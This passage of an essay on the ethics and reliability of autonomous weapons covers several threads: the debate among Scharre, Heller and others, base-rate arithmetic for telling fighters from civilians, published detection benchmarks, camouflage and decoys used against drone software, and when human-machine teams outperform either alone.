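Even the route about automated targeting includes a lot of ordinary guidance. The paper describes the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which American aircraft attacked for seven years, with hundreds of sorties and bombs, before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. Using fewer and smaller bombs can spare people who live nearby, but a person chose the bridge, and the laser only helped the bombs hit it. Similarly, the paper's air-to-air missile uses radar to find its target after launch, but the operator had already decided what it should hit.

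The bomb that scatters tank-hunting munitions comes closer to autonomy, because its sensors pick out individual vehicles. It would count as autonomous if a commander sent it to search a district for any tank, though perhaps not if he had already chosen the formation to attack. It would probably harm fewer civilians than unguided explosives scattered over the same ground, but its advantage over a guided missile that a person aims at one tank is much less clear.

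The rocket-defence guns are the paper's best case for real autonomy. They often fire too fast for a person to approve each shot, they fire at munitions rather than people, and they give troops time to think before shooting back at a village. Scouting robots, which the paper also lists under self-defence, give troops time too, but a person can drive them.

The United States concluded that states should encourage these technologies rather than stigmatise or ban them. Its examples do little to support that conclusion for autonomous weapons, because a ban on weapons that select human targets would not affect the video software, the damage estimates, the self-destructing shells or the rocket-defence guns. The paper also describes what the equipment can do but does not measure how many civilians it has saved.

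### A girl with a radio

Even if recognition works and the software applies the law correctly, the law may permit an attack that decent soldiers would not carry out. Scharre, an analyst and former US Army Ranger, gives an example in *Army of None* (2018), a Carnegie Council talk about his book of the same name.

Early in the war in Afghanistan, his sniper team hid on a mountaintop near the Pakistani border to watch for Taliban fighters. There was little cover, and the nearby villagers soon knew the team was there. A girl of about five or six came out with a couple of goats and walked in a long circle around the soldiers, looking at them. The soldiers later realised that they had heard her radio and that she had been reporting their position. Soon after she left, Taliban fighters arrived. The gunfight brought out the whole village, and the team had to leave.

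Afterwards the soldiers discussed what to do next time. They thought they might stop any civilian who approached and search them for a radio, so that they would know how long they had. Nobody suggested shooting the girl. Scharre believes shooting her would have been legal, because she was scouting for the enemy, but wrong. He says a machine programmed to comply with the laws of war would have killed her.

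His view of the law is at least plausible. *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, a 2023 article by the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, cites ICRC guidance under which even young children may lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. The guidance gives identifying targets as an example of taking part.

But Scharre's conclusion about the machine goes too far. The law allowed soldiers to shoot the girl but did not require them to. A machine would have killed her only if its instructions were to attack everyone it legally could. Arkin's governor would have needed a further rule requiring attacks on scouts, and an army could also forbid its machines to fire at small children.

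The harder problem is that someone has to think of the rule beforehand. Stanford News' *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity* reports that Scharre asked in a later lecture how anyone would begin to write such rules. A published ban on shooting children might also encourage the enemy to send more children. Soldiers also have options that a missile-carrying drone lacks, such as walking over and searching someone.

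Sparing the girl was risky for the Rangers, and her report probably brought the fighters. Their decision also depended on seeing that she was a child. The soldiers in Kunar did not see that they were dealing with children, so any compassion they felt for children did not help.

### Would better results be enough?

Heller defends machines more fully than Arkin does. He complains that critics compare them with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and keeps his temper. He considers compassion irrelevant to whether an attack is lawful. He also thinks that human anger and stress lead to more deaths than compassion prevents, and that sparing a lawful target can lead to worse outcomes. The Taliban fighters who followed the girl are perhaps an example, though Scharre would presumably make the same choice again.

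Some of Heller's opponents would reject autonomous weapons even if they killed fewer civilians. Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on executions, argued that a machine that determines whether to use force against a person treats that person as "an object eligible for mechanized targeting". Others say such a machine reduces the victim to a data point. This dignity objection applies to enemy soldiers as well as civilians.

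Heller replies that the people who chose the machine's target profile and launched it made the decision, not the machine. He adds that the person under a missile can hardly tell whether a human or a program aimed it, and that much modern killing by humans is just as impersonal. A bomber crew at 25,000 feet does not see its victims' faces, and American drones have struck groups of unidentified men because their behaviour matched a pattern.

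It would therefore be inconsistent to accept those strikes and reject autonomous weapons on grounds of dignity alone, though a critic can consistently condemn both. Heller concedes that nobody can refute a person who thinks being killed by a machine is worse than being killed by mistake, but he doubts that many people would still think so if they knew the numbers. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher who opposes the weapons, grants that fewer civilian deaths would make a strong case for them. The philosophers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser suggest that a fall from 10,000 civilian deaths to 1,000 might well outweigh their own moral objection.

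More specifically, the ICRC worries that people who launch an autonomous weapon do not know exactly what it will hit, so they arguably do not apply their intention to each attack. Heller answers with the Mark 46, a torpedo that armed forces have used since the 1960s and that seeks out any submarine within range. That is a poor precedent for trucks in farmland because, as Scharre points out, a large metal object under the sea is a military submarine, though it may be a friendly one. An intention to sink submarines therefore covers almost everything the torpedo can find, whereas a weapon launched to destroy ammunition trucks could hit a farmer's truck that nobody intended to attack.

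Critics also ask who would be held responsible for the farmer's death. A court cannot punish the weapon. The commander meant to hit ammunition, and the programmer may have left the company years earlier. Scharre argues that an autonomous weapon is "no more a legal agent than an M16 rifle is", so the law binds the people who use it. Heller argues that critics exaggerate the accountability gap and that criminal responsibility hardly differs between human soldiers and autonomous weapons. Marta Bo, a scholar who disagrees with Heller about much else, also disputes that such gaps are inevitable, according to the Harvard National Security Journal's *Heller Symposium*.

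They are probably right about criminal law. A soldier who honestly mistakes a farmer for a fighter generally commits no war crime, so a court would often convict nobody in that case either. But punishment is only one part of responsibility. An army can ask the soldier what he saw, and retrain him. After a machine's mistake, somebody needs the sensor records, the skill to work out why the software produced the wrong label, and the authority to withdraw every weapon that runs the same software. With Arkin's governor, somebody accepts responsibility in advance but may be unable to foresee the mistake. Arkin listed how to assign responsibility clearly among the unsolved problems.

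Heller argues that the law mostly depends on what people visibly do, in response to critics who say that soldiers must judge other people's intentions and that machines cannot. A soldier in enemy uniform is a lawful target even if he has no wish to fight, and a soldier who wants to surrender must show it, for example by raising his hands. In principle, a camera can detect both the uniform and the raised hands.

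Human Rights Watch gave the difficult case of a frightened mother running after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. Heller thinks that a machine might recognise the toys, or the mother's words, as well as a person would. But he admits that a human soldier would be better able to tell that the children are playing if the guns look real and she shouts nothing clear. He also accepts that machines will struggle to judge the military value of a strike, which a proportionality assessment requires.

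His distinction between behaviour and intention helps less than it seems to, because even if only behaviour matters legally, somebody still has to work out what the behaviour is. In Kunar, "digging in a weapon" and "cutting grass" both fitted what the soldiers saw.

*On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (Schwarz and Renic, 2025) is one of the replies to Heller, who quotes from it in his own 2025 response, *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. In the quoted passages, Schwarz and Renic object that Heller compares flawed soldiers with "an imagined system of perfect rationality" instead of the weapons that armies actually have. Developers often train such systems on small, artificial or unsuitable datasets that don't resemble the battlefield. Schwarz and Renic also object that a machine has no conception of what a life is worth.

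Heller agrees that people should distrust manufacturers' claims. He says an army may use an autonomous weapon in a particular situation only if the weapon complies with the law there at least as well as human soldiers do, and the state wanting to use it must prove this. He expects weapons to meet this standard first in the air and at sea, while in dense cities that may take decades or never happen. Training has limits for people too, since no exercise can reproduce the fear of death. Machines can practise without sleep, and engineers can correct them more easily than an army can change human nature.

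This standard is reasonable, but it greatly limits the argument because it doesn't justify using a weapon in a place where nobody has made the comparison. Heller also says that his position, unlike his critics', is falsifiable. But he gives no date for his prediction that machines will "one day" follow the law better than soldiers, so no failure so far can refute it.

Bo objects mainly that comparing humans with machines misses how armed forces use AI, which is mostly in human-machine teams. She worries that software will shape the choices of the people who are supposed to control it, and that they will trust it too much. Heller replies that too much trust does harm only when the software is wrong, and that people also ignore good advice. He concludes that we want humans in the loop only when we cannot trust the weapons.

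That treats trust as one overall judgment about a weapon. A program may be more accurate than an analyst on average and still mislabel a truck that she would have recognised. In that case the farmer is safer if the analyst has a say in the decision, as long as she doesn't overrule the program too often when it is right.

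## How well can machines tell fighters from civilians?

Heller would allow an autonomous weapon only where it follows the law at least as well as soldiers do. Checking that requires knowing how often the machine and soldiers each mistake civilians for fighters in the same place. Nobody seems to have published both error rates for any weapon in use, but researchers have tested how well software finds vehicles, people and drones in images. The software can do well when the object is large, in plain view and similar to the images it was trained on, but it does much worse otherwise.

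### From an image to a label

A recognition system starts with a sensor, usually a camera that records visible light or heat. According to CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War*, the extra equipment on a small Ukrainian attack drone can be just a camera and a chip. The software helps the operator recognise an object and lock on to it.

The chip runs a classifier, a program that labels parts of an image. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's Military Academy, explains in RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* that developers feed the program a very large number of labelled images, and it learns to associate colours, patterns and textures with the labels. The developers don't write rules such as "a tank has a turret". The classifier can rely on any visual difference between the labelled groups, so if most of the trucks labelled "military" are green, it will tend to label a green truck as military.

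For each object, the classifier produces a label and a confidence score, typically between 0 and 1. People set a threshold, and the system ignores everything that scores below it. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) used software with a threshold of 0.35 to mark the vehicles in a set of images, then corrected the false and missing marks by eye.

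A score of 0.9 can be taken to mean that the label is right nine times out of ten only if somebody has compared scores with the truth in similar conditions. Extra measures of uncertainty may not help much. *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026) examined one for software that detects drones. The measure looked useful overall because it caught easy errors, which already had low scores. Among confident detections, it ranked errors no better than the ordinary score did. This is a problem for Arkin's ethical governor, which relies on the score.

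### A thousand people, twenty fighters

Suppose a drone has 1,000 people in view in a town, and 20 of them are fighters. The machine flags 90 per cent of the fighters and 5 per cent of the civilians. That is 18 fighters and 49 civilians, so only about 27 per cent of the people it flags are fighters.

The result is so poor because the town has 49 civilians for every fighter. A flag is fairly strong evidence, since the machine is 18 times as likely to flag a given fighter as a given civilian (90 divided by 5). But because civilians so outnumber fighters, the people it flags still include 49 civilians for every 18 fighters.

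In general, let *p* be the share of fighters among the people in view, *s* the share of fighters that the machine flags, and *q* the share of civilians that it flags. The share of flagged people who really are fighters is then

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

If 500 of the 1,000 people were fighters, the same machine would flag 450 fighters and 25 civilians, and 95 per cent of its flags would be right. A manufacturer could test it at the front, where nearly everyone in view is a soldier, and honestly report an excellent result, even though most of its flags in the town would be wrong.

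Moving the threshold changes both kinds of error. The rates in this table are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Threshold | Fighters flagged (of 20) | Civilians flagged (of 980) | Flagged people who are fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19 | 147 | 11% |
| Medium (the example) | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| High | 12 | 10 | 55% |
| Very high | 4 | 1 | 80% |

If an army wants to find 18 of the 20 fighters and have nine out of ten flags be right, it can flag only two civilians. The false positive rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. Raising the threshold alone will not achieve this, because the system would also miss more fighters. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) models a system that flags anyone who matches enough suspicious attributes. Requiring more matches reduces false positives very quickly at first, but once the system requires more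 than a real target usually has, it misses more targets, which offsets some of the gain.

This effect can surprise people who build such systems. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), a paper on detecting malicious computer commands, reports far more false positives than the developers expected, again because malicious commands were so rare. The paper recommends having analysts sift through the false alarms, since missing an attack is worse. That makes sense when a false alarm takes up a few minutes of an analyst's time, but a false alarm in the town could kill a civilian.

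The arithmetic applies to soldiers too, but a patrol mostly examines people it already has some reason to suspect, so fighters are less rare among them. Software can scan everyone in a district, which is one of its attractions but also gives it many more civilians to misidentify. A flag need not lead to an attack, and a person who checks each one well could clear many of the 49 civilians.

### Recognising a tank and judging a person

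The example assumes that a camera can see who is a fighter. That assumption roughly holds for a tank or an active military radar, since these objects are nearly always military. But a person's status depends on what he is doing and why, and it can change in a moment. Laurent Gisel of the ICRC points out in Savage Minds' *Autonomous Weapons and Killer Robots* that a fighter who surrenders or is wounded becomes protected from attack.

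Appearances can also mislead. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) lists ways a fighter can conceal his status, such as wearing no uniform, hiding his weapons or travelling with a child. A farmer may carry a rifle to protect his animals, so even a perfect rifle detector would flag him and miss a fighter whose rifle is hidden.

Even a correct label may not be enough to decide whether to attack. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes an imagined case in which an AI assistant detects movement around an enemy armoured vehicle and recommends sending a small drone for a closer look. The drone finds wounded soldiers. The assistant had recognised the vehicle correctly, but the wounded soldiers change what a lawful attack would require. Because the case is imagined, it doesn't show that any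 real system would notice the wounded.

Training a classifier to tell fighters from civilians is difficult partly because people must first label the training examples correctly. Anyone who knows tanks can label a picture of one, but labelling a person in a video as a fighter requires knowing who that person was, and an army may have only its own guess. The soldiers in Kunar would have labelled the girls on the ridge as fighters before the police called. A program trained on such labels would learn the soldiers' mistakes too.

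*Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey of the field, finds that many public collections of aerial images of people are for search and rescue. Rescuers need to find a person, such as a swimmer in the water, but do not need to know whether that person is a fighter or a civilian.

Some systems try to infer whether someone is a fighter without using images. Wood and colleagues describe Lavender, an Israeli database that reportedly scores people on patterns of phone calls, social media connections and frequent changes of residence. Members of an armed group may well move house often, but so do families fleeing bombs. Outsiders know about Lavender mainly from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts.

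### The sky, the sea and a city street

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026), who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, argues that how well machines can tell fighters from civilians depends mostly on the environment. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little clutter and sensors can easily distinguish objects. A city street in wartime is full of rubble, burned-out vehicles, civilians moving unpredictably and enemies trying to blend in. A child crouching by the road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Ramos thinks AI "structurally cannot" replace human judgment in such places, however much data it has.

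At least one supporter of autonomous weapons makes almost the same distinction. *How the United States can take the lead in autonomous warfare*, a column in The Blaze, describes telling ships apart in the Taiwan Strait as "nearly trivial" in a declared war zone with little civilian traffic, but calls for a human to authorise every attack in downtown Tehran.

But human observers fail on the ground too, as Ramos's own story shows. In August 2009, his platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the Khowst mountains. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a gunshot and one by a ricochet. Ramos admits that AI that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the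 outcome, but he objects to letting a machine make the final decision.

His story is good evidence that ground combat is hard to interpret, and Kunar and Uruzgan support this too. His argument also needs evidence that people interpret it better than machines, which the story doesn't provide. But soldiers' failures don't show that a machine would do better either. All of Ramos's sources agreed, so a program with the same intercepts and a similar view of the ridge might well have reached the same conclusion.

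Telling fighters from civilians in the sky and at sea can be harder than either side suggests. The crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an airliner, and a strait has little civilian traffic only after the merchant ships have left. *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) describes a simulation in which general-purpose AI models looked at pictures of approaching drones and gave orders to defenders. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled two of three civilian drones as hostile, in one case citing its "clear quadcopter design with propeller guards". Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised that drone as civilian but misidentified another. These are small commercial models, not military software, so their errors are weak evidence about real air defences. The errors do suggest that a drone's purpose can be hard to judge even when an empty background makes the drone easy to find.

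### What the published tests measured

Precision is the share of the machine's labels that are right, and recall is the share of the real objects that it finds. In the town, the machine had a precision of 27 per cent and a recall of 90 per cent. Researchers often combine the two across many thresholds into a score called average precision, which runs from 0 to 100. This score also depends on whether the program draws its box in the right place, so an average precision of 30 doesn't mean that the program recognised 30 per cent of the objects.

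Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, tested publicly available programs on 3,316 images from military sites in France and Norway. The images are not public, so none of the programs could have been trained on them. The best average precision was 29.3 overall and 27.1 for images from the air. On a stricter version of the score, no program got above 10 for small objects seen from the air, meaning those at most about 32 by 32 pixels. A person under a high-flying drone could easily be smaller than that.

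These figures probably understate what an army could achieve. None of the programs had been trained on military images, and they lost some marks for trivial reasons, such as leaving a tank's barrel out of the box. People who appeared large and close were much easier to detect, and the programs scored at least 58 on those even without extra training. But the test didn't measure whether the programs could tell fighters from civilians, because it had one label for all people and another for all vehicles, from family cars to battle tanks. Liezenga and colleagues note that a human operator would have to judge the threat.

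Training on military images does not remove the problem. Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026) trained a program on 1,700 drone images with labels such as "tank", "radar" and "soldier" (*Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*). Depending on the type of image, precision was between 62 and 75 per cent and recall between 56 and 67 per cent. The study was small and simulated its night, heat and fog images by altering ordinary ones. More importantly, the images have no label for civilians. If a farmer appeared in one, the program could only label him as a soldier or a piece of equipment, or ignore him.

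Bad weather mostly makes detection software miss objects. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) found that average precision for detecting drones fell by 96 per cent between clear air and the thickest fog, with most of the drop occurring in light to moderate fog. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026), which used synthetic weather, also found that the main failure was missed drones rather than false positives.

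Neither study tested whether software also misses people on the ground in fog. If it does, an autonomous weapon would presumably not attack them, which is reassuring, but the warning software that CNA proposes would give no warning about civilians it missed.

The most impressive results come from drone guidance in Ukraine. Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* reports a CSIS finding that autonomous navigation raised the rate of successful attacks from 10–20 per cent to as much as 80 per cent. Breaking Defense (2025) reports a three- to fourfold improvement. The drones do better largely because they no longer need a stable radio link and constant manual control.

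That hit rate, however, measures only whether the drone reached its target, so a drone that hit the wrong truck would presumably count as a success. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* adds that such systems typically don't find, select and attack targets entirely by themselves. A Ukrainian drone pilot whose unit had tested AI targeting told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and performed badly against moving vehicles.

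Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that uses AI to find objects in military imagery. Bloomberg reported in 2024, according to the Kyiv Independent, that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven managed about 60 per cent, and 30 per cent in snow. These figures are too old to describe Maven today, and they cover tanks, not fighters and civilians. The current system lets people validate its AI's labels, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, which bases part of its description on unpublished documents from Palantir.

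No newer comparison of this kind seems to be public. Armed forces generally don't disclose the thresholds they use, what their test images contained, or how often their software labels a civilian as a fighter. This secrecy is one reason why outsiders had to rely partly on wreckage to work out what happened at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Some secrecy is reasonable, since an enemy could use the error rates to plan disguises. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking any claim that a system meets Heller's standard.

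The numbers that do become public are often about speed or quantity. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?* advertises software that detects Russian hardware in 2.2 seconds. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reports on an American company's plan to train drone software on 500,000 hours of video from the war. The makers of South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile trained its software on more than 800,000 frames, which Wood and colleagues calculate would last less than ten hours as video. The comparison is a little unfair, because carefully chosen stills can be much more varied than continuous film. Half a million hours of footage from the front may also contain very few civilians.

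### Zebra stripes and mannequins

Enemies also adapt to the software. In 2026 Russian forces began painting military trucks with vivid stripes, apparently to confuse the AI on Ukrainian drones. Ukraine was using American-made Hornet drones to attack trucks on roads that civilians also use. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace expert at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the stripes push the trucks "out of distribution", meaning they no longer resemble the training images. A person can still recognize a striped truck easily, but the classifier needs retraining on thousands of pictures of them, and the Russians can then change the pattern. Photographs already show a truck with black-and-white swirls.

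How well the paint works is unknown. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology initiative, told RFE/RL that it keeps adapting to new camouflage but would not discuss specifics. It also said that a human authorises every strike.

Part of the danger to civilians comes from how engineers respond to disguised military vehicles. They can detect more disguised trucks by loosening the software's criteria for a military truck, but it may then misidentify more civilian trucks as military. De Cubber warns that a program trained on military buses should not label school buses as military. But if the program reliably excludes school buses, an unscrupulous army has a reason to travel in them.

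Russian forces have also tried the opposite trick, using mannequins as decoy soldiers. In November 2026, UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* described roadside pickup trucks with uniformed mannequins and mock machine guns. Miller's *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones* (2026) reported the same tactic, which dates back to the Second World War. UNN says there is no reliable data on whether it works. If it does, drones will attack mannequins beside roads that civilians may be using.

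Deception fools people too. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Édouard Maurin (2026) recalls that his first mission in a command post at Pokrovsk, in January 2025, was to make a fake radio call because the Russians were listening. A program that combined intercepts with video would have received the same false message as the human listeners.

### Why testing cannot cover everything

Suppose a weapon is tested on civilians in 1,000 independent trials and never flags one as a fighter. That result would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its true false positive rate is below about 0.3 per cent. In a district with 100,000 civilians, that could still mean 300 people wrongly flagged. More error-free trials would lower the limit, but it only applies to situations like those in the trials, and the enemy will look for different ones.

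Testers can try to anticipate the conditions a program will face. Stein and colleagues did this with camouflage, using a program trained to recognise 15 types of military vehicle from uncamouflaged pictures. Its average precision fell from 86.6 to 56.8 when the vehicles had branches, netting or special camouflage sheets over them, although most of the pictures were close-ups in which the vehicle was clearly visible. They then used an AI image editor to add fake camouflage to some of the training pictures. This raised average precision on real camouflaged vehicles to 69.9, even though the training pictures included no real camouflage.

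So engineers can prepare for a disguise they have not photographed, and Ramos is too quick to say that more data won't help. But the method worked only where the image editor could draw the disguise accurately. It could draw branches and netting, which are common in ordinary pictures. It drew multi-spectral camouflage badly. This is a military covering that also hides a vehicle from sensors outside visible light, and it is uncommon in ordinary pictures. Training on the editor's versions lowered average precision on real multi-spectral camouflage from 75.4 to 70.9, though a difference that small could be chance. The score rose above 75.4 only after Stein and colleagues gave the editor 14 real examples. An army that first meets a new disguise in battle has to collect those examples during the fighting, while the weapon is already in use.

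Retraining software for one condition can also create errors in others. Levy Birkental and colleagues improved drone detection in fog by including fog in the training, but accuracy in clear skies fell by 9.1 per cent. An army that retrains its software for every new paint scheme would therefore need to repeat the old tests, including the ones with civilians, and may have only a few days to do so before the paint changes again.

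## When does a human with a machine do better than either alone?

An army can have a person check what its recognition software finds. In *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare*, Scharre (2015) argued that the best results would come from "human and machine intelligences working together". He called such a team a centaur, after the mythical creature that is half human and half horse.

He reasons that people and machines have different weaknesses. Machines are fast and precise but brittle, meaning they can beat people at a narrow task and then fail badly when conditions change. People are slower but cope better with surprises. According to *Conscientious Centaurs* (Alexander, 2025), most military concepts now assume some partnership of this kind. In experiments, though, teams of people and AI have on average done worse than the better of the two alone.

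### Operator, moral judge and safeguard

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a 2016 report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, Scharre separates three jobs that people do in an attack. The essential operator does something the weapon needs in order to hit its target. The moral agent judges whether destroying the target is worth the harm. The fail-safe stops the attack if the weapon malfunctions or the situation changes.

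In one of his examples, an aircrew did all three jobs within seconds. On 17 April 1999, two American F-15E jets set out to destroy a mobile radar in Serbia. One launched a weapon that a crew member steered using an infrared picture from its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the crew member steered the weapon into an empty field several hundred metres away. The recording later showed a Serbian Orthodox church and nothing that anyone could positively identify as a radar.

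Scharre expects machines to take over the operator's job in many weapons, often more accurately, while people keep the other two. The American C-RAM, a gun that defends bases against rockets and mortar shells, already works roughly like this. Its radars find and track the incoming shell, and the software keeps the gun from firing into a sector around any friendly aircraft. A person then confirms that the target is a rocket or shell and that no friendly aircraft is in the way, and presses a button to authorise the shot. The software tracks aircraft more reliably than a person could, and the person can react to something the designers did not foresee.

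But the jobs of steering and judging may be hard to separate. The crew over Serbia saw the steeple because somebody had to steer. If the weapon had flown itself to the coordinates, somebody would have had to watch the picture purely as a precaution, and a commander short of staff might well have given that person other work. Scharre admits in a footnote that the pressures on armies to automate the steering could also make it harder for people to judge and intervene. In 2003 the Patriot, an American air-defence system, shot down two friendly aircraft with people in the loop. CNAS (2026) reports that automation contributed to the operators' poor understanding of what the system was doing.

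A person in the team is useful only under certain conditions. CNAS's *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) asks that people have enough time, and enough information about the weapon, the target and the situation, to decide whether an attack is lawful. It does not ask for real-time supervision, which many cruise missiles also lack.

Part of Scharre's case for human-machine teams does not depend on how well they perform. In a 2021 Metis interview, *What degree of human involvement should there be in the use of force?*, he asked what role people should keep in lethal decisions even if robots could do anything we wanted. Someone who thinks a person should answer for each killing will want a human in the team however accurate the machines become. But Alexander argues that soldiers who work closely with an autonomous weapon could feel responsible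 for a wrongful killing they did not choose. Whether these teams protect civilians better is a separate question, and Scharre's main evidence that they do came from chess.

### What happened to the centaurs in chess

Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. A year later he played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, with a computer helping each player. Internet Chess Club (2025) describes this as the first match of "Advanced Chess". Scharre wrote in 2016 that teams of a person and a computer played better than people or programs alone.

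Later tournaments, called freestyle chess, allowed any mixture of people and programs. *The Rise and Fall*, a history on a personal website, counts eight in one series between 2005 and 2008. Grandmasters with powerful hardware led three of the four finalist teams in the first tournament, but two amateurs from New Hampshire, playing as ZackS, won it.

The amateurs presumably did not understand chess better than the grandmasters did. According to *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, players usually ran several programs and decided which one to follow when the programs disagreed, rather than adding their own chess judgment.

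It is hard to measure how much these people added, because the obvious way to grade a very good move is to use a stronger program. University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* describes an earlier comparison that graded the moves with Rybka 3. Many of the freestyle teams had played with older versions of Rybka, which could bias the grades, so the comparison had to start again with an unrelated program.

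The advantage did not last, as Scharre had foreseen. In another footnote to his 2016 report, he wrote that in games with only 30 to 60 seconds for a move, the person already added nothing and might introduce errors. He compared these games to missile defence, where attacks can come too quickly for people to respond. He expected the same to become true of slower games as programs improved, until people added nothing at any speed. By 2023 he thought this had happened. He said of chess in the U.S. Army War College podcast *AI: Centaurs Versus Minotaurs* (2023) that "the human just gets in the way".

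According to Scharre, Kasparov now describes the human as a shepherd who picks the right program for each job. Even that role has shrunk in chess. Marginal Revolution reports that choosing between the leading engines matters again because they work on such different principles, but that a program now makes the choice.

People may have remained useful longest in correspondence chess, where they have days to think about a move. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* says the engine does not do all the work, because people and engines research openings together. But the article also recommends a database of correspondence games, which gives ChessBase a reason to be optimistic. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, a veteran player is more pessimistic. He remembers when players worked mainly from printed material and Hans Berliner won the world championship by three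 points, and he expects other professions to run into similar trouble.

Some military writing, such as the Modern War Institute's *Strategic Centaurs*, still repeats that a human and a machine play better chess together than either could alone, which was true for a few years. Chess has fixed rules and hides no pieces from either player, so we can infer little from its history about whether or when software will surpass people at telling a farmer from a fighter. But it does show that a team's advantage can disappear simply because one member improves. Sparrow, Scharre's opponent in the podcast, expects machines to end up directing many of the people they work with.

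### Adding a person to the town

In the invented town from the last section, the machine flagged 90 per cent of the 20 fighters and 5 per cent of the 980 civilians. Suppose a person looks at the same people and does worse on both counts, flagging 80 per cent of the fighters and 10 per cent of the civilians.

Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the person is no more likely to misjudge someone the machine has misjudged. The chance that both flag a fighter is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the chance that both flag a civilian is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. If either flag is enough, the chances rise to 0.98 for a fighter and 0.145 for a civilian.

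| Who must flag someone | Fighters flagged (of 20) | Civilians flagged (of 980) | Flagged people who are fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| Person alone | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| Both must agree | 14 | 5 | 75% |
| Either is enough | 20 | 142 | 12% |

Requiring the human and the machine to agree spares 44 of the 49 civilians the machine would have flagged on its own, even though the human is less accurate than the machine. Raising the machine's threshold could not do as well. At the "high" setting in the earlier table, the machine found only 12 fighters and still flagged 10 civilians.

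Under this rule, the person has to check only the 67 people the machine flagged, rather than all 1,000. This saves a lot of work, but nobody then looks for the two fighters the machine missed.

Under the agreement rule, however, the army misses about six fighters instead of two, and those fighters may kill soldiers or other civilians. Compared with the machine alone, the team misses 3.6 more fighters (before rounding) and wrongly flags 44 fewer civilians. The team is therefore better unless the army considers one missed fighter worse than about 12 wrongly flagged civilians.

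If a flag from either the human or the machine is enough, the team finds 1.6 more fighters than the machine alone but also flags 93 more civilians. This rule makes sense only if missing one fighter is worse than wrongly flagging about 58 civilians. It would be indefensible for launching missiles but could be sensible for deciding whom to watch for longer. It also suits warnings that a target looks like a civilian. If either the human or the machine can stop an attack with such a warning, the attack goes ahead only when both agree on it.

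Accuracy, the share of people judged correctly, would be a poor way to compare the human, the machine and the team. The machine alone makes 51 mistakes in the town, so a device that never flagged anyone would score better, with only 20. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) makes the related point about trust that a system that strikes less reliably than another can be more ethical if it holds back because civilians are near.

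### When both make the same mistake

The figure of five civilians in the table is correct only if the software and the analyst make errors independently, and in practice they often don't. A farmer with a rifle on his back, for example, may look like a fighter to both for the same reason.

Suppose the person still flags 10 per cent of civilians overall, but makes more of those mistakes about civilians the machine has also wrongly flagged. If the person flags half of the machine's 49 false positives, the agreement rule flags about 25 civilians instead of 5. If the person flags all 49, the second check spares no civilians, but it can still cause more fighters to be missed.

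In general, let *q*₁ and *q*₂ be the shares of civilians that the machine and the person flag, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their errors. The share of civilians whom both flag is

*q*₁*q*₂ + *ρ*√(*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)*q*₂(1 − *q*₂)).

With the town's numbers, even a correlation of 0.3 raises the number of civilians from five to 24. A manufacturer who tests the software and the analyst separately would never notice, because each would have the same error rate as before.

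A human and a machine tend to make the same errors when they use the same picture, or when the software learned its labels from soldiers who make those errors. They also share errors when the analyst sees the machine's label first and is inclined to accept it, a tendency called automation bias. A second check is more useful if it draws on different information. In Kunar, for example, a villager who knew that girls cut grass on that ridge would have helped the soldiers more than a program analyzing images from a similar lens.

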